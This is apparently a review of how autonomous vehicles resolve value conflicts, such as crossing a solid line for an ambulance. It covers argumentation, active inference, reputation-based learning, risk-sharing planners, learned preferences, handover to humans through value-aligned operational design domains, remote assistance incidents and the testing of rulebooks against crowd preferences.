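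The same reasoning justifies crossing the solid line. Crossing may save the patient's life and harms nobody if the right lane is empty, so it is the right choice under any ranking that puts life first, even if nobody has written a rule about ambulances and solid lines. But if a motorcyclist is riding in the right lane, the arguments for and against crossing are both based on protecting human life, so ranking the values cannot resolve the conflict. The method guarantees a single answer only if there is no cycle of arguments that attack one another and are all based on the same value. Here, the arguments for and against crossing form such a cycle.

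A person would ask how likely and how serious each harm is, but the labels show only whether a step promotes or demotes a value. In a longer version of the work, Bench-Capon and Modgil leave the extent of promotion or demotion to future research. They would take the ranking of values from court decisions and from stories that teach values, such as fables. They reject data mining for this purpose because it finds rules but not the exceptional cases in which a machine should break them. Court decisions seem the better source for a car because a manufacturer could cite them if someone challenged the ranking.

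Argumentation makes a single decision easy to explain. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) describes a car that hits a tree rather than braking hard or hitting a dog or a street lamp. The explanation is that hard braking would harm the passengers, and that the safety of citizens ranks above the protection of animals. An engineer reading this can immediately ask why hitting a tree would harm the passengers less than braking. Predicting which rules a car will break is harder, because that depends on the labels of every possible step as well as the ranking. Bench-Capon and Modgil worked through their example by hand and did not test it in a simulator.

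### Preferences that depend on context

A siren may come from a parallel street rather than from an ambulance behind the car. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) include this uncertainty in the decision in *Normative active inference*, the source of the case of the siren and the solid line. They use active inference, a theory from the life sciences in which an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions that should lead to the observations it prefers. Each preference is a number measuring how desirable an observation is.

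For each plan, the software calculates a quantity called expected free energy:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the predicted observations differ from the preferred ones. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the observations would be even if the software knew the true situation. The software is more likely to choose a plan with a lower G.

The car's preferences depend on the legal context, which the software has to infer from the line and the siren. The car has a mild preference for reaching the right lane in normal traffic and a much stronger one in an emergency. In both contexts, it also has a strong preference for avoiding honking from other drivers, who honk when it crosses a solid line. Only the emergency preference for reaching the right lane is strong enough to outweigh the honking.

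The model starts with a 12.5 per cent probability of an emergency, and its siren signal is correct 87.5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing the siren once raises the probability to 50 per cent, and hearing it again raises it to 87.5 per cent, provided the context has not changed in between. Constant and colleagues ran seven simulations of ten decisions each:

| Line | Siren | Result |
|---|---|---|
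| Solid | Off | Stays in its lane, with low confidence |
| Solid | On | Crosses confidently, despite the honking |
| Broken | Off | Crosses, with low confidence |
| Broken | On | Crosses, with growing confidence |
| Solid, then broken | Off | Waits for the broken line, then crosses |
| Solid, then broken | On | Crosses the solid line early |
| Solid, then broken | Off, then on | Crosses the solid line, but becomes confident later |

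A fixed order (make way if there is a siren, otherwise respect a solid line, otherwise move to the right) would have chosen the same lane as the model every time. The model adds a measure of confidence. Constant and colleagues regard low confidence as useful vigilance while the context is unclear, and suggest displaying the measure as a coloured light on the car's roof so that other drivers can respond to it.

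However, the simulated road contains nothing to hit and the only penalty for crossing is the honking, so the results provide no evidence about whether crossing would be safe. Constant and colleagues also set the preferences by hand for this one task, and they describe the model as a module that a larger system could consult. The model is small enough for an inspector to read every number in it. But the inspector would have to run it to find out how certain the car must be of an emergency before it crosses, whereas a fixed order includes that condition in the rule.

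### Legal limits and learned customs

Drivers also follow customs that nobody has written down, such as how sharply to brake when a siren approaches. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines such customs with written rules. One component lists the actions that safety and the law permit in each situation. If the software selects any other action, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. A second component learns from examples of driving which actions people prefer.

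The car itself learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The amount of reward depends on a quantity called reputation, which tracks how well the car has complied with the rules and customs. For each of the two, the system measures the distance d between the chosen action and the nearest acceptable one, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

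alignment = max((τ − d)/τ, 0)

Here τ is the distance at which the score reaches zero. The system takes the lower of the two scores, δ, and updates the reputation w:

new w = min(w + α(eʷ − 1) + 0.001, δ)

A breach lowers the car's reputation, w, immediately, but good behaviour restores it gradually, at a rate set by α. The system multiplies each positive reward by w and each negative one by 2 − w. Suppose τ is 1 km/h and a car with a perfect reputation drives 0.4 km/h faster than custom allows. Its reputation falls to 0.6, so a reward of 10 shrinks to 6 and a penalty of 1 grows to 1.4.

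Varys and colleagues first tried this on a grid of 49 squares, where custom forbade walking on nine squares of lawn. When a lost reputation took four steps to recover, the route that crossed the most lawn scored 86, compared with 67 for the route around it. When recovery took nine steps, the lawn route scored −8, while the route around still scored 67.

They then used a traffic simulator in which a car had to cross a junction as quickly as possible but give way to a vehicle from the north. They compared the full method with versions that used only the rules or only the customs.

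| Driver | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 21.7–22.5 seconds | Stop and give way |
| Rules and customs | About 22.5 seconds | Stops and gives way |
| Rules only | About 15 seconds | Accelerates abruptly to avoid having to wait |
| Customs only | About 16 seconds | Accelerates normally but does not give way |

The full method's speeds deviated from the human drivers' by an average of 0.8 km/h, and the two did not differ significantly (p = 0.42). It matched them this closely only when a lost reputation took 45 steps (4.5 seconds) to recover. With faster recovery, the car crossed in about 20 seconds, quicker than any of the human drivers.

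The "human" drivers were simulated using the same traffic model that enforced the safety rules. The test therefore shows that the method can imitate a simulator, but not whether it can learn the customs of real drivers.

HAVA handles the ambulance case worse than a fixed order does. If the permitted actions exclude crossing a solid line, the car can never cross, just as the ambulance can never pass the bollards. The car would even lose reputation for obeying the law, because custom requires it to move over and the lower of the two scores counts. Designers could add an exception for emergency vehicles, but they would have to foresee the case, as with a rulebook. If they instead treated the solid line as a custom rather than a law, the car could cross whenever the reward outweighed the loss of reputation.

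The method is more useful for choosing among lawful actions, such as deciding how gently to pull over once the rules allow it. Inspectors can still read the rules but not the customs, which are encoded in a neural network. Varys and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot distinguish considerate from inconsiderate driving if both are legal and occur in the data.

### Sharing out the risk

A motorcyclist in the right lane matters more than honking or custom, and how much more depends on the chance and severity of a crash. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, base the car's decision on these quantities. Their planner generates many trajectories and estimates the risk that each one creates for every road user:

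R = p × H

Here p is the probability of a collision and H is the expected harm, from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner calculates p from these predictions. H is calculated from the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, using figures from American crash data. It excludes property damage and does not take account of personal characteristics such as age.

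The planner sets aside any trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, unless no other is available. In one example, the car stays behind some cyclists because overtaking them would exceed the limit. Among the acceptable trajectories, the planner chooses the one with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and travel time. If none is acceptable, only risk counts. The risk cost is:

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

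| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B | The average risk of all road users |
| J_E | The average difference in risk between any two road users |
| J_M | The greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| J_R | Each road user's risk multiplied by their share of responsibility for it, added up |

The weights w determine how much each principle counts. The last term, J_R, gives less consideration to people who create the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. (The printed formula has J_B here, but the text makes clear that it means J_R.) J_R should also be divided by the number of road users, as J_B is. Otherwise the formula can reward the car for increasing the risk to someone who bears much of the responsibility, which Geisslinger and colleagues expressly want to prevent.

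The ambulance case shows how much the car's choice depends on the weights. The table gives invented risks, in thousandths, for the car's passenger, a motorcyclist in the right lane and the patient. Staying in the lane puts all three at some risk because the ambulance has to squeeze past.

| Option | Passenger | Motorcyclist | Patient | Average | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the lane | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
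| Cross the line | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

Crossing has the lower average but places most of the risk on the motorcyclist. If the average and the difference have equal weight and the other two terms are ignored, staying has the lower total, 4 compared with 6 for crossing, so the car stays. It crosses only if the difference has less than a quarter of the weight of the average. A fixed order that ranks avoiding collisions first would also keep the car in its lane if staying made a collision less likely, but it would do so even if crossing added very little danger and the patient was severely ill.

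The example includes the patient's risk from delay, but the published planner counts only harm from collisions. Without that risk, even the average is lower for staying, at 3 against 3.5. The formula also has no term for the solid line, so it treats solid and broken lines alike unless another part of the software enforces the rule. A risk planner therefore needs a measure of medical urgency and some representation of the law to handle this case properly.

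Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios and examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one, but exposed other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. In the simulated accidents, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same harm under both planners, though there were few accidents. The other road users did not react to the car, so the simulation left out the responsibility term.

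Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) object in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some of its ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another, according to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). In the ambulance example, minimizing average risk conflicts with distributing risk equally. People care about both, so a conflict between them is not in itself a defect. Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle the same weight in their tests and left the final weights to social consensus.

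Tolksdorf and colleagues add the criticism that the planner estimates every risk from the car's point of view. The car's plan may include a lane change that the motorcyclist doesn't know about. Their planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's next move, and minimises the average of the risk estimated from the car's point of view and the risk estimated from theirs. This matters when a car crosses a solid line, because the line gives other road users a reason to expect that it won't.

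Tolksdorf and colleagues tested their planner in 683 simulated scenarios at junctions, at merging points and on a highway. Compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective, it reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and increased the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. A planner that considered only the others' perspectives had the worst overall result, because it put the car at so much risk. The car merged into a narrow gap when others could predict it well, but slowed down and took a larger one when they could not. But the researchers set the others' uncertainty by hand, because models that predict it are still at an early stage.

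Similar measures can guide learning. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares learning agents with and without ethical constraints in simulations of real traffic scenes. In one scene, an agent without them tried to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road with congested oncoming traffic, leaving an uncomfortably small gap.

Risk planners can weigh a large danger against a small one, which neither a ranking of values nor a strict order of rules does well. They can also record the estimated risk to each person, so an investigator could see whom a manoeuvre put at risk. It is harder to check whether the estimates were right, because they depend on a neural network's predictions and a simple model of injury.

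### Learning priorities from people

Since experts disagree about the weights, some researchers try to infer them from people's judgements. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for training chatbots. People compare pairs of actions and choose the one they consider more ethical. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the driving software then learns to earn as much of this reward as possible. If R is the predicted reward of an action, the model assumes that the probability of someone preferring action A to action B is:

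P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The software takes over from the ordinary planner only when braking cannot prevent a collision, and chooses whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 such scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. They represented each scenario as 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each path. Two people with no training in ethics supplied the comparisons.

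Researchers tried to teach driving software two moral theories. In the utilitarian version, the correct action was the one that hit the fewest pedestrians. In the Kantian version, it was always to stay on course, on the grounds that one must never use a person as a means to an end. This is a crude reading of Kant, since a car that swerves onto an empty verge doesn't use anyone as a means.

The software learned the Kantian version reliably but had much more trouble with the utilitarian one. The main reason is that the Kantian answer never changed, so a program could get every case right without using any information about the scenario. Mbrice and colleagues therefore treat the Kantian version only as a check that the training worked. The utilitarian answer required the software to compare casualties, but the two human raters whose feedback trained it tended to reward staying on course or sacrificing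 the car's occupants, even if actively swerving would have hit fewer people.

With human feedback, the utilitarian version chose the correct action in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 per cent). When Mbrice and colleagues removed the feedback and rewarded the software directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The gap is large, though the two figures may not be strictly comparable, since 90.3 per cent of 40 is not a whole number.

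The results only partly support Mbrice and colleagues' conclusion that the software faithfully learned how people judge such cases. The software trained with feedback never swerved left, although that was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, so a program that always swerved left would probably have done better. A preference for self-sacrifice does not explain why it would swerve right but never left. The researchers also report that the reward model overfitted, learning accidental features of the raters' answers. Because there were only two raters, nobody can tell whether the answers reflect a general human tendency or the habits of those two people.

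The software would not apply to the ambulance case, because no collision is imminent. Designers could use the same method by asking people whether the car should cross the line, and they would not have to write down every consideration. But if raters judge harm from action more severely than harm from inaction, the car might learn to block the ambulance. This priority would be explicit in a fixed order but hard to see in a reward model. Mbrice and colleagues did not test the software in a driving simulator, so it has only chosen between actions on a list.

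*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that weighs explicit values against each other. The method first learns from experts' comparisons how well each option serves each value, then infers from a person's choices how much weight that person gives to each value. In the paper's example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a highway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the city totals −5.6 and the highway −5.4, so the highway is the better choice. A strict order with efficiency first would choose the city. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights mean little without the units, since measuring efficiency on a different scale could reverse the result.

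In a test on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, simulated drivers chose routes by sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The weights the method learned predicted which of two routes a driver would prefer in at least 95 per cent of cases, but they were not always the driver's real weights. One driver gave no weight to sustainability, 33 per cent to comfort and 67 per cent to efficiency, but the method inferred 15, 40 and 45 per cent. Both sets of weights led to the same routes because fast roads also used less fuel.

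The ambulance case has the same difficulty. Some drivers cross the line to help the patient, while others do it to escape the siren and the pressure from behind. Both groups behave identically until an ambulance approaches silently or a police car uses its siren to get through a traffic jam. Software that had learned the wrong reason would then make the wrong choice, and its good record until then would not have revealed the problem.

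People may also hold different values, in which case average weights may represent none of them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore proposes a method that groups people with similar values and learns a set of weights for each group. The method has so far been used only in artificial environments, and it reveals disagreements between groups without resolving them.

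Because the learned weights are explicit, designers can use them to find cases where groups would disagree about crossing the line for an ambulance, rather than putting the weights straight into a car. They can discuss those cases with the people affected, then write the result into a rulebook as a priority or an exception. An inspector can read that rule before the car encounters such a case.

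## When should the vehicle pass the decision to someone else?

Even a carefully discussed rulebook will not set priorities for every conflict, and there may be others that people do not want a machine to decide. In 2023 Rakow and Schwammberger argued that a vehicle should return moral control to a person whenever it cannot choose with enough confidence. It may lack confidence because its sensor data is poor or because moral judgements clash, as they do over whether Robin Hood was right to steal for the poor. Developers would therefore have to settle in advance which decisions the vehicle may make and who makes the rest.

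### The value-aligned operational design domain

Rakow and colleagues propose recording this division in a value-aligned operational design domain (VODD). A VODD specifies the operating conditions of an ordinary ODD and also the goals that the vehicle may sacrifice on its own authority. Designers may leave some goals unranked, as in a rulebook, and refine the order later, for example using feedback from users.

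A VODD also contains three kinds of conditions. Entry conditions must hold before the vehicle may start using the ranking, and invariants must hold while the vehicle is using it. Exit conditions end the vehicle's authority and specify who decides next. Because the vehicle can only estimate whether a condition holds, each condition has a required level of confidence.

One car can have many VODDs. On AIhub, Rakow and her co-authors suggest that arriving on time may outrank saving fuel when the passenger has an important meeting, and that the order may be reversed on a leisure trip. A car can also leave one VODD and enter another, so when it turns off the motorway it could switch to a ranking for city streets without involving a person.

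Rakow and colleagues distinguish three processes for handling a conflict. In conflict resolution, the vehicle chooses an action itself. In conflict delegation, it makes someone else responsible for the choice. In conflict transfer, it hands over control. A car can delegate without transferring, for instance by asking a passenger to accept a delay while it keeps driving. Transferring control without delegating the decision is more dangerous, because a driver may take over the steering without knowing what there is to decide.

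### A 50-minute trip on the highway

In the published example, a car on a highway may choose for itself between reducing emissions, saving travel time and keeping traffic flowing. The driver tolerates a 20 per cent longer journey.

| Part of the VODD | Content | Required confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emissions, travel time and traffic flow, unranked | – | The car makes the trade-offs |
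| Entry | The car does not plan to leave the highway within 60 seconds | Not stated | The car may start using the VODD |
| Invariants | It is on the highway in normal traffic, does not plan to leave within 30 seconds and is heading for location Z | Not stated | The car may go on using it |
| First exit | The journey will take over 20 per cent longer | 85% | The car asks the driver |
| Second exit | The car must leave the highway within 30 seconds | 70% | The car transfers control |

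Suppose the trip normally takes 50 minutes at 100 km/h, which makes it 83 kilometres long. The limit is then 60 minutes. The car may slow to 90 km/h to reduce emissions and arrive after about 56 minutes without asking anyone.

After half an hour at this speed, the car learns of a queue ahead that will delay it by five minutes. It would arrive after 60.5 minutes if it stayed at 90 km/h, or after 58 if it returned to 100 km/h. The example does not specify which forecast determines whether the car consults the driver. It should be the faster one, since otherwise the car would bother the driver about a delay it could avoid by giving up some of the fuel saving.

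The required confidence determines which mistakes the car makes. At 80 per cent confidence that the trip will exceed 60 minutes, the car does not ask the driver, although it will be late on four out of five such trips if its forecasts are accurate. A lower threshold would warn the driver about more late trips but raise more false alarms. Rakow and colleagues do not explain why they chose 85 per cent for one exit and 70 for the other. A plausible reason is that an unnecessary handover takes the driver a little effort, while a missed one leaves the car driving on a slip road with a ranking that nobody approved for that road.

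They also do not explain why the limit is 60 seconds for entering the VODD but 30 seconds for leaving it, though the difference prevents very short stays. If both limits were 30 seconds, a car that planned to leave the highway in 31 seconds could enter the VODD and have to leave it a second later. With a 60-second limit for entry, the car can use the VODD for at least half a minute unless its plans change.

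The first exit is delegation, because the driver decides about the delay while the car keeps driving. The second is a transfer, though the car hands over because the domain ends, not because values clash. The example also has a gap. If a crash ahead disrupts traffic, the invariant about normal traffic fails, but neither exit condition specifies who takes over unless the delay also exceeds 20 per cent. Developers could find such gaps by checking whether every way of breaking an invariant leads to an exit.

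### The last moment for an answer

Rakow and colleagues sketch an architecture around the usual cycle of sensing, planning and acting. The planner draws on a store of VODDs, and another component looks for conflicts. If a conflict exceeds what the active VODD allows, a transfer component contacts the authority named in the exit condition. It estimates how long it can wait for an answer and prepares a fallback manoeuvre in case none arrives.

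Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a broken-down lorry 200 metres ahead and could pass it only by crossing a solid line. To stop gently, the car must start braking 40 metres before the lorry, so it has 160 metres, or about eleven and a half seconds, to get permission to pass. If no answer arrives, it stops behind the lorry and can wait for as long as the authority needs. The German procedure with a technical supervisor also relies on stopping to remove the deadline, but this works less well in a fast lane, where stopping is itself dangerous.

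The recipient also needs to know what the conflict is. Rakow and colleagues build explanations from the three elements of their conflict model. After a conflict, the car reports what it tried to do, which goal this served, what another road user did to prevent it and how the car understood the situation. When it expects a conflict, it also reports what it believes the other road user sees, wants and will do. In the lorry case, the car might report that it intends to cross the line to reach its destination, believes the oncoming lane is clear and expects the lorry to stay where it is. A supervisor can check each of these against the camera picture.

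The explanation has to suit the person who receives it. A passenger who must decide about a delay needs the expected arrival time, while a supervisor needs to know which rule the car would break. Choosing the few facts that matter is difficult, and Rakow and colleagues list it as an open problem.

Finally, the car keeps a record of conflicts it could not resolve or had not met before. Developers can turn these conflicts into test cases, and traffic authorities can use the record to revise the rules. How a car should adapt when the rules change is also an open question. Rakow and colleagues suggest altering the entry and exit conditions of its VODDs.

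As of December 2026, nobody appears to have reported an implementation of VODDs, even in a simulator. But research on drivers and the operation of driverless cars both provide evidence on whether the people asked to take over a decision could do what the design requires of them.

### How quickly drivers can take over

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how people regain control of automated cars. It defines takeover time as the time from the car's request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually identify that input by the driver turning the steering wheel more than about two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent.

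Zhang and colleagues' 2019 analysis covers 520 takeover cases from the literature. Mean takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, for which Liang and her co-authors calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers who were already watching the road.

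Average takeover times are not enough to judge safety, because the drivers who matter most are the long tail who need much more time than the mean. Heavy traffic can also lengthen takeovers. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one.

Drivers also need time after their first movement to understand the scene and act on it. Liang and colleagues compared recommended warning times with measured takeover times and found an average difference of six seconds. The recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Experiments often use seven seconds, but Gold and colleagues found that drivers who had seven seconds still understood little of the situation around them. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that takeover time alone does not show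 whether a takeover is safe.

By these figures, the 30 seconds in the highway example is ample for most drivers and may even be too long. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers go worse when the warning is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm. A car that transfers control at 70 per cent confidence would make this mistake more likely, because up to three in ten of its requests would be unnecessary. However, one study found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues therefore propose predicting each driver's takeover time, for instance from where the driver is looking, and adding a buffer. A VODD could use such a prediction instead of the fixed 30 seconds.

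These experiments measure how fast people resume driving, which is easier than judging a value conflict. A driver who looks up from a film can brake for a stationary car almost by reflex, but deciding whether to cross a solid line for an ambulance takes longer because the driver first has to notice the ambulance, the line and whoever is in the next lane.

### What remote assistants do

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so their operators employ assistants in control centres. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works, and their replies describe arrangements that partly resemble a VODD. May Mobility's arrangement comes closest, because its assistants may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour. If no assistant responds to a truck run by the developer Aurora, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling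 off the freeway (Aurora, 2026).

Waymo describes its assistants as advisers. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, and an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The car keeps driving while it waits and usually settles the question itself before the answer arrives. Waymo says it did not design these requests for avoiding collisions in real time. About 70 assistants are on duty at a time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars.

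The delay is mostly the time people take to respond. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts the median one-way transmission time at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Five seconds is a realistic time for someone to look at a scene and reply. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 70 metres in that time, compared with about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds.

Companies that allow remote control let operators take over only when a car is stopped or nearly stopped, so it would not help a car that has to make a decision at speed. As a last resort, Tesla's operators can take over a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training.

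Remote assistance also differs from delegation as Rakow and colleagues define it. All seven companies say that the vehicle ignores dangerous advice, so the car makes the final decision. This is reasonable because the scene may have changed while the advice was being sent, but it means that the assistant is responsible for the decision only if the car accepts the advice. A sensible division would let the person decide which value should give way, for instance whether to cross the line, and let the car reject the advice only if the manoeuvre has become physically unsafe.

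The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need this help. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge whether one assistant for 43 cars is enough, or how many conflicts the cars resolve alone.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

A car that has time to ask a person for help can still get a wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, describes one such case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, after Waymo had installed its software update for school buses, an empty Waymo car in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car was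 the first vehicle to stop, and it asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

Until it received the answer, the car did roughly what a VODD would require. It detected its own uncertainty, stopped and asked someone else. But the question was about a fact, and the person got it wrong. Rakow and colleagues require a level of confidence for the vehicle's own estimates but not for the answers it receives.

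They could close this gap by treating an assistant's answer as further evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's software estimates a 90 per cent chance of an active school bus and that assistants answer 2 per cent of such questions wrongly. By Bayes' rule, a "No" still leaves a chance of more than 15 per cent that children are boarding. A car that had to be 99 per cent sure before passing would have stayed where it was or asked a second assistant, and with no passenger on board, waiting would have caused almost no inconvenience.

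A fuller explanation might also have helped. The question didn't include the car's goal or what it would do next. The assistant might have looked again after reading that the car had stopped for a possible school bus and would drive past it if the answer was "No". Longer messages take longer to read, but this decision wasn't urgent.

As Markey's office points out, the incident weakens the companies' assurance that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. It does not explain the other school-bus violations, because neither the NTSB nor NHTSA has established that remote assistants played a part in them.

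### Conflicts that last one second

The dog in the suburban street is a much harder case because there is no time to pass the decision to someone else. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a dog 15 metres ahead in 1.1 seconds. Drivers take 2.72 seconds on average to make their first movement, and the car would travel 38 metres in that time. A remote assistant would still be trying to understand the scene by then.

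The collision with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 followed this pattern. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked by itself, according to the NTSB. A remote assistant called the emergency services only after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries.

Rakow and colleagues also mention an "ethical module" as a possible recipient. Software can respond within a second, but passing the conflict to such a module leaves the decision with its developers, who make it months earlier. They should discuss that decision with the people affected, as with any other ranking.

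This leaves a problem for VODDs. Rakow and colleagues, citing the German ethics commission, want the vehicle to hand over contested conflicts that it may not be allowed to resolve by itself. Yet some of the most contested conflicts, such as whom to endanger in a crash, also leave the least time to respond. If the car lacks authority under its VODD and nobody else can answer in time, the outcome depends on the fallback manoeuvre. Braking in the lane is not a neutral fallback in the suburban street, because the car would hit the dog.

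Rakow and Schwammberger expect that a vehicle without moral guidance would probably behave badly in such emergencies. Designers therefore need to rank the goals behind each fallback manoeuvre as carefully as the goals that apply inside the VODD. They can reserve handover for conflicts that give a person time to think, such as a blocked lane or a late arrival.

### Who is to blame after a handover

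A handover can also change who gets the blame. The NTSB published its preliminary account of the Austin incident on 3 March 2026 and left the probable cause open. Two days later, School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The assistant did make an error, but Waymo worded the question and let one person's answer settle it. In its letter to Markey, the company also said that it measures assistants on speed as well as accuracy and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake.

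In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety researcher Koopman (2026) argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe as a combination. This approach is better because people who answer many similar questions will sometimes be wrong, and the company, unlike an individual assistant, can predict roughly how often and design the car to tolerate those errors.

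The same reasoning applies to a driver who gets control a second before a crash. The log would show a human driving at impact, although the driver had no chance to prevent the crash. It would be unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision that reached them too late to understand or act on.

German law avoids the worst of this problem for driverless vehicles. Under the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the technical supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. The supervisor therefore has real power over the outcome, and normally uses it when the car has already stopped.

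The conflict record that Rakow and colleagues propose could help investigators elsewhere apply the same standard. For every handover, it would need to include when the car first detected the conflict, when it sent the request, what information it gave the recipient, and the last moment when an answer was still feasible. If the car sent the request after that moment, responsibility stayed with its designers.

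## How can anyone check that a vehicle respects the values it should?

A record of each handover helps investigators after something goes wrong, but developers and regulators also need evidence before a vehicle reaches the road. They have to check whether the rules reflect what people value, whether the vehicle follows those rules, and whether its behaviour stays acceptable after release. A vehicle can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it can frighten cyclists while following its rules, or fail to detect a bicycle even though everyone endorses the rules it was given.

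### Comparing a rulebook with people's preferences

To find out whether a rulebook matches people's judgements, researchers show people two trajectories, ask which they prefer and count how often the rulebook ranks the same one higher. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected such preferences at the self-driving company Motional and published them in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They created 92 simulated traffic scenarios and 576 ways for a car to drive through them. Sixty-five people watched pairs of videos showing the same scenario driven in two ways and chose the more reasonable driving. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

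People often disagreed. In one pair, for example, ten of 14 chose the same video. To combine the answers, Helou and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each trajectory x a positive score s(x) so that this formula fits the answers as closely as possible:

P(x preferred to y) = s(x) / (s(x) + s(y))

The trajectory with the higher score counts as the correct choice. By this standard, the median participant chose correctly 84.1 per cent of the time.

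*ScenicRules*, the benchmark mentioned earlier, used the same data in February 2026 to test its own rulebook. It sorts 19 rules into seven groups:

| Group, from highest priority | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Prevent direct harm to road users |
| Road compliance | Keep the car where it is supposed to drive |
| Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother when there is no immediate danger |
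| Social interpretability | Make the car's behaviour predictable to others |
| Precautionary | Reduce risks that may arise soon |
| Progress and passenger comfort (two groups) | Reach the destination; give a smooth ride |

The benchmark's term for this is a "hierarchical rulebook". Each group has its own internal order, and users change priorities by moving whole groups. For a car with weak brakes, they might move the precautionary and safety-enhancing groups up. Grouping makes the choice manageable because seven groups can be ordered in only 5,040 ways, while nineteen separate rules allow more than 10³⁵ priority orders, counting incomplete ones.

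The table compares the results with those of three models from the 2021 study. One is a rulebook that experts wrote without seeing the preference data. The rulebook left 118 of the pairs undecided, so a small decision tree trained on the data was used for those. The other two models, logistic regression and a random forest, learned entirely from the data.

| Method | Agreement with people's preferences |
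|---|---|
| 2021 rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| *ScenicRules* | 80.9% |
| *ScenicRules* with tuned thresholds | 81.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% |
| *ScenicRules* with a separate order for each scenario | 85.1–86.0% |

The first five results are too close to show which method is best, because each varied by about two percentage points or more when the researchers divided the data differently. Encouragingly, rules written without the data did about as well as models trained on it.

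The last result looks better than the median participant, but it is not a fair test. For each scenario, the researchers kept the safety-critical group on top and chose the order of the other four groups that best matched people's preferences in that scenario. They chose among 24 possible orders using an average of only 18 pairs per scenario. They measured agreement on the same pairs and report no test on held-out pairs. Agreement could hardly fall, because the default order was one of the candidates. The researchers conclude that people's priorities depend on context. This is plausible, but a five-point gain obtained this way is weak evidence for it.

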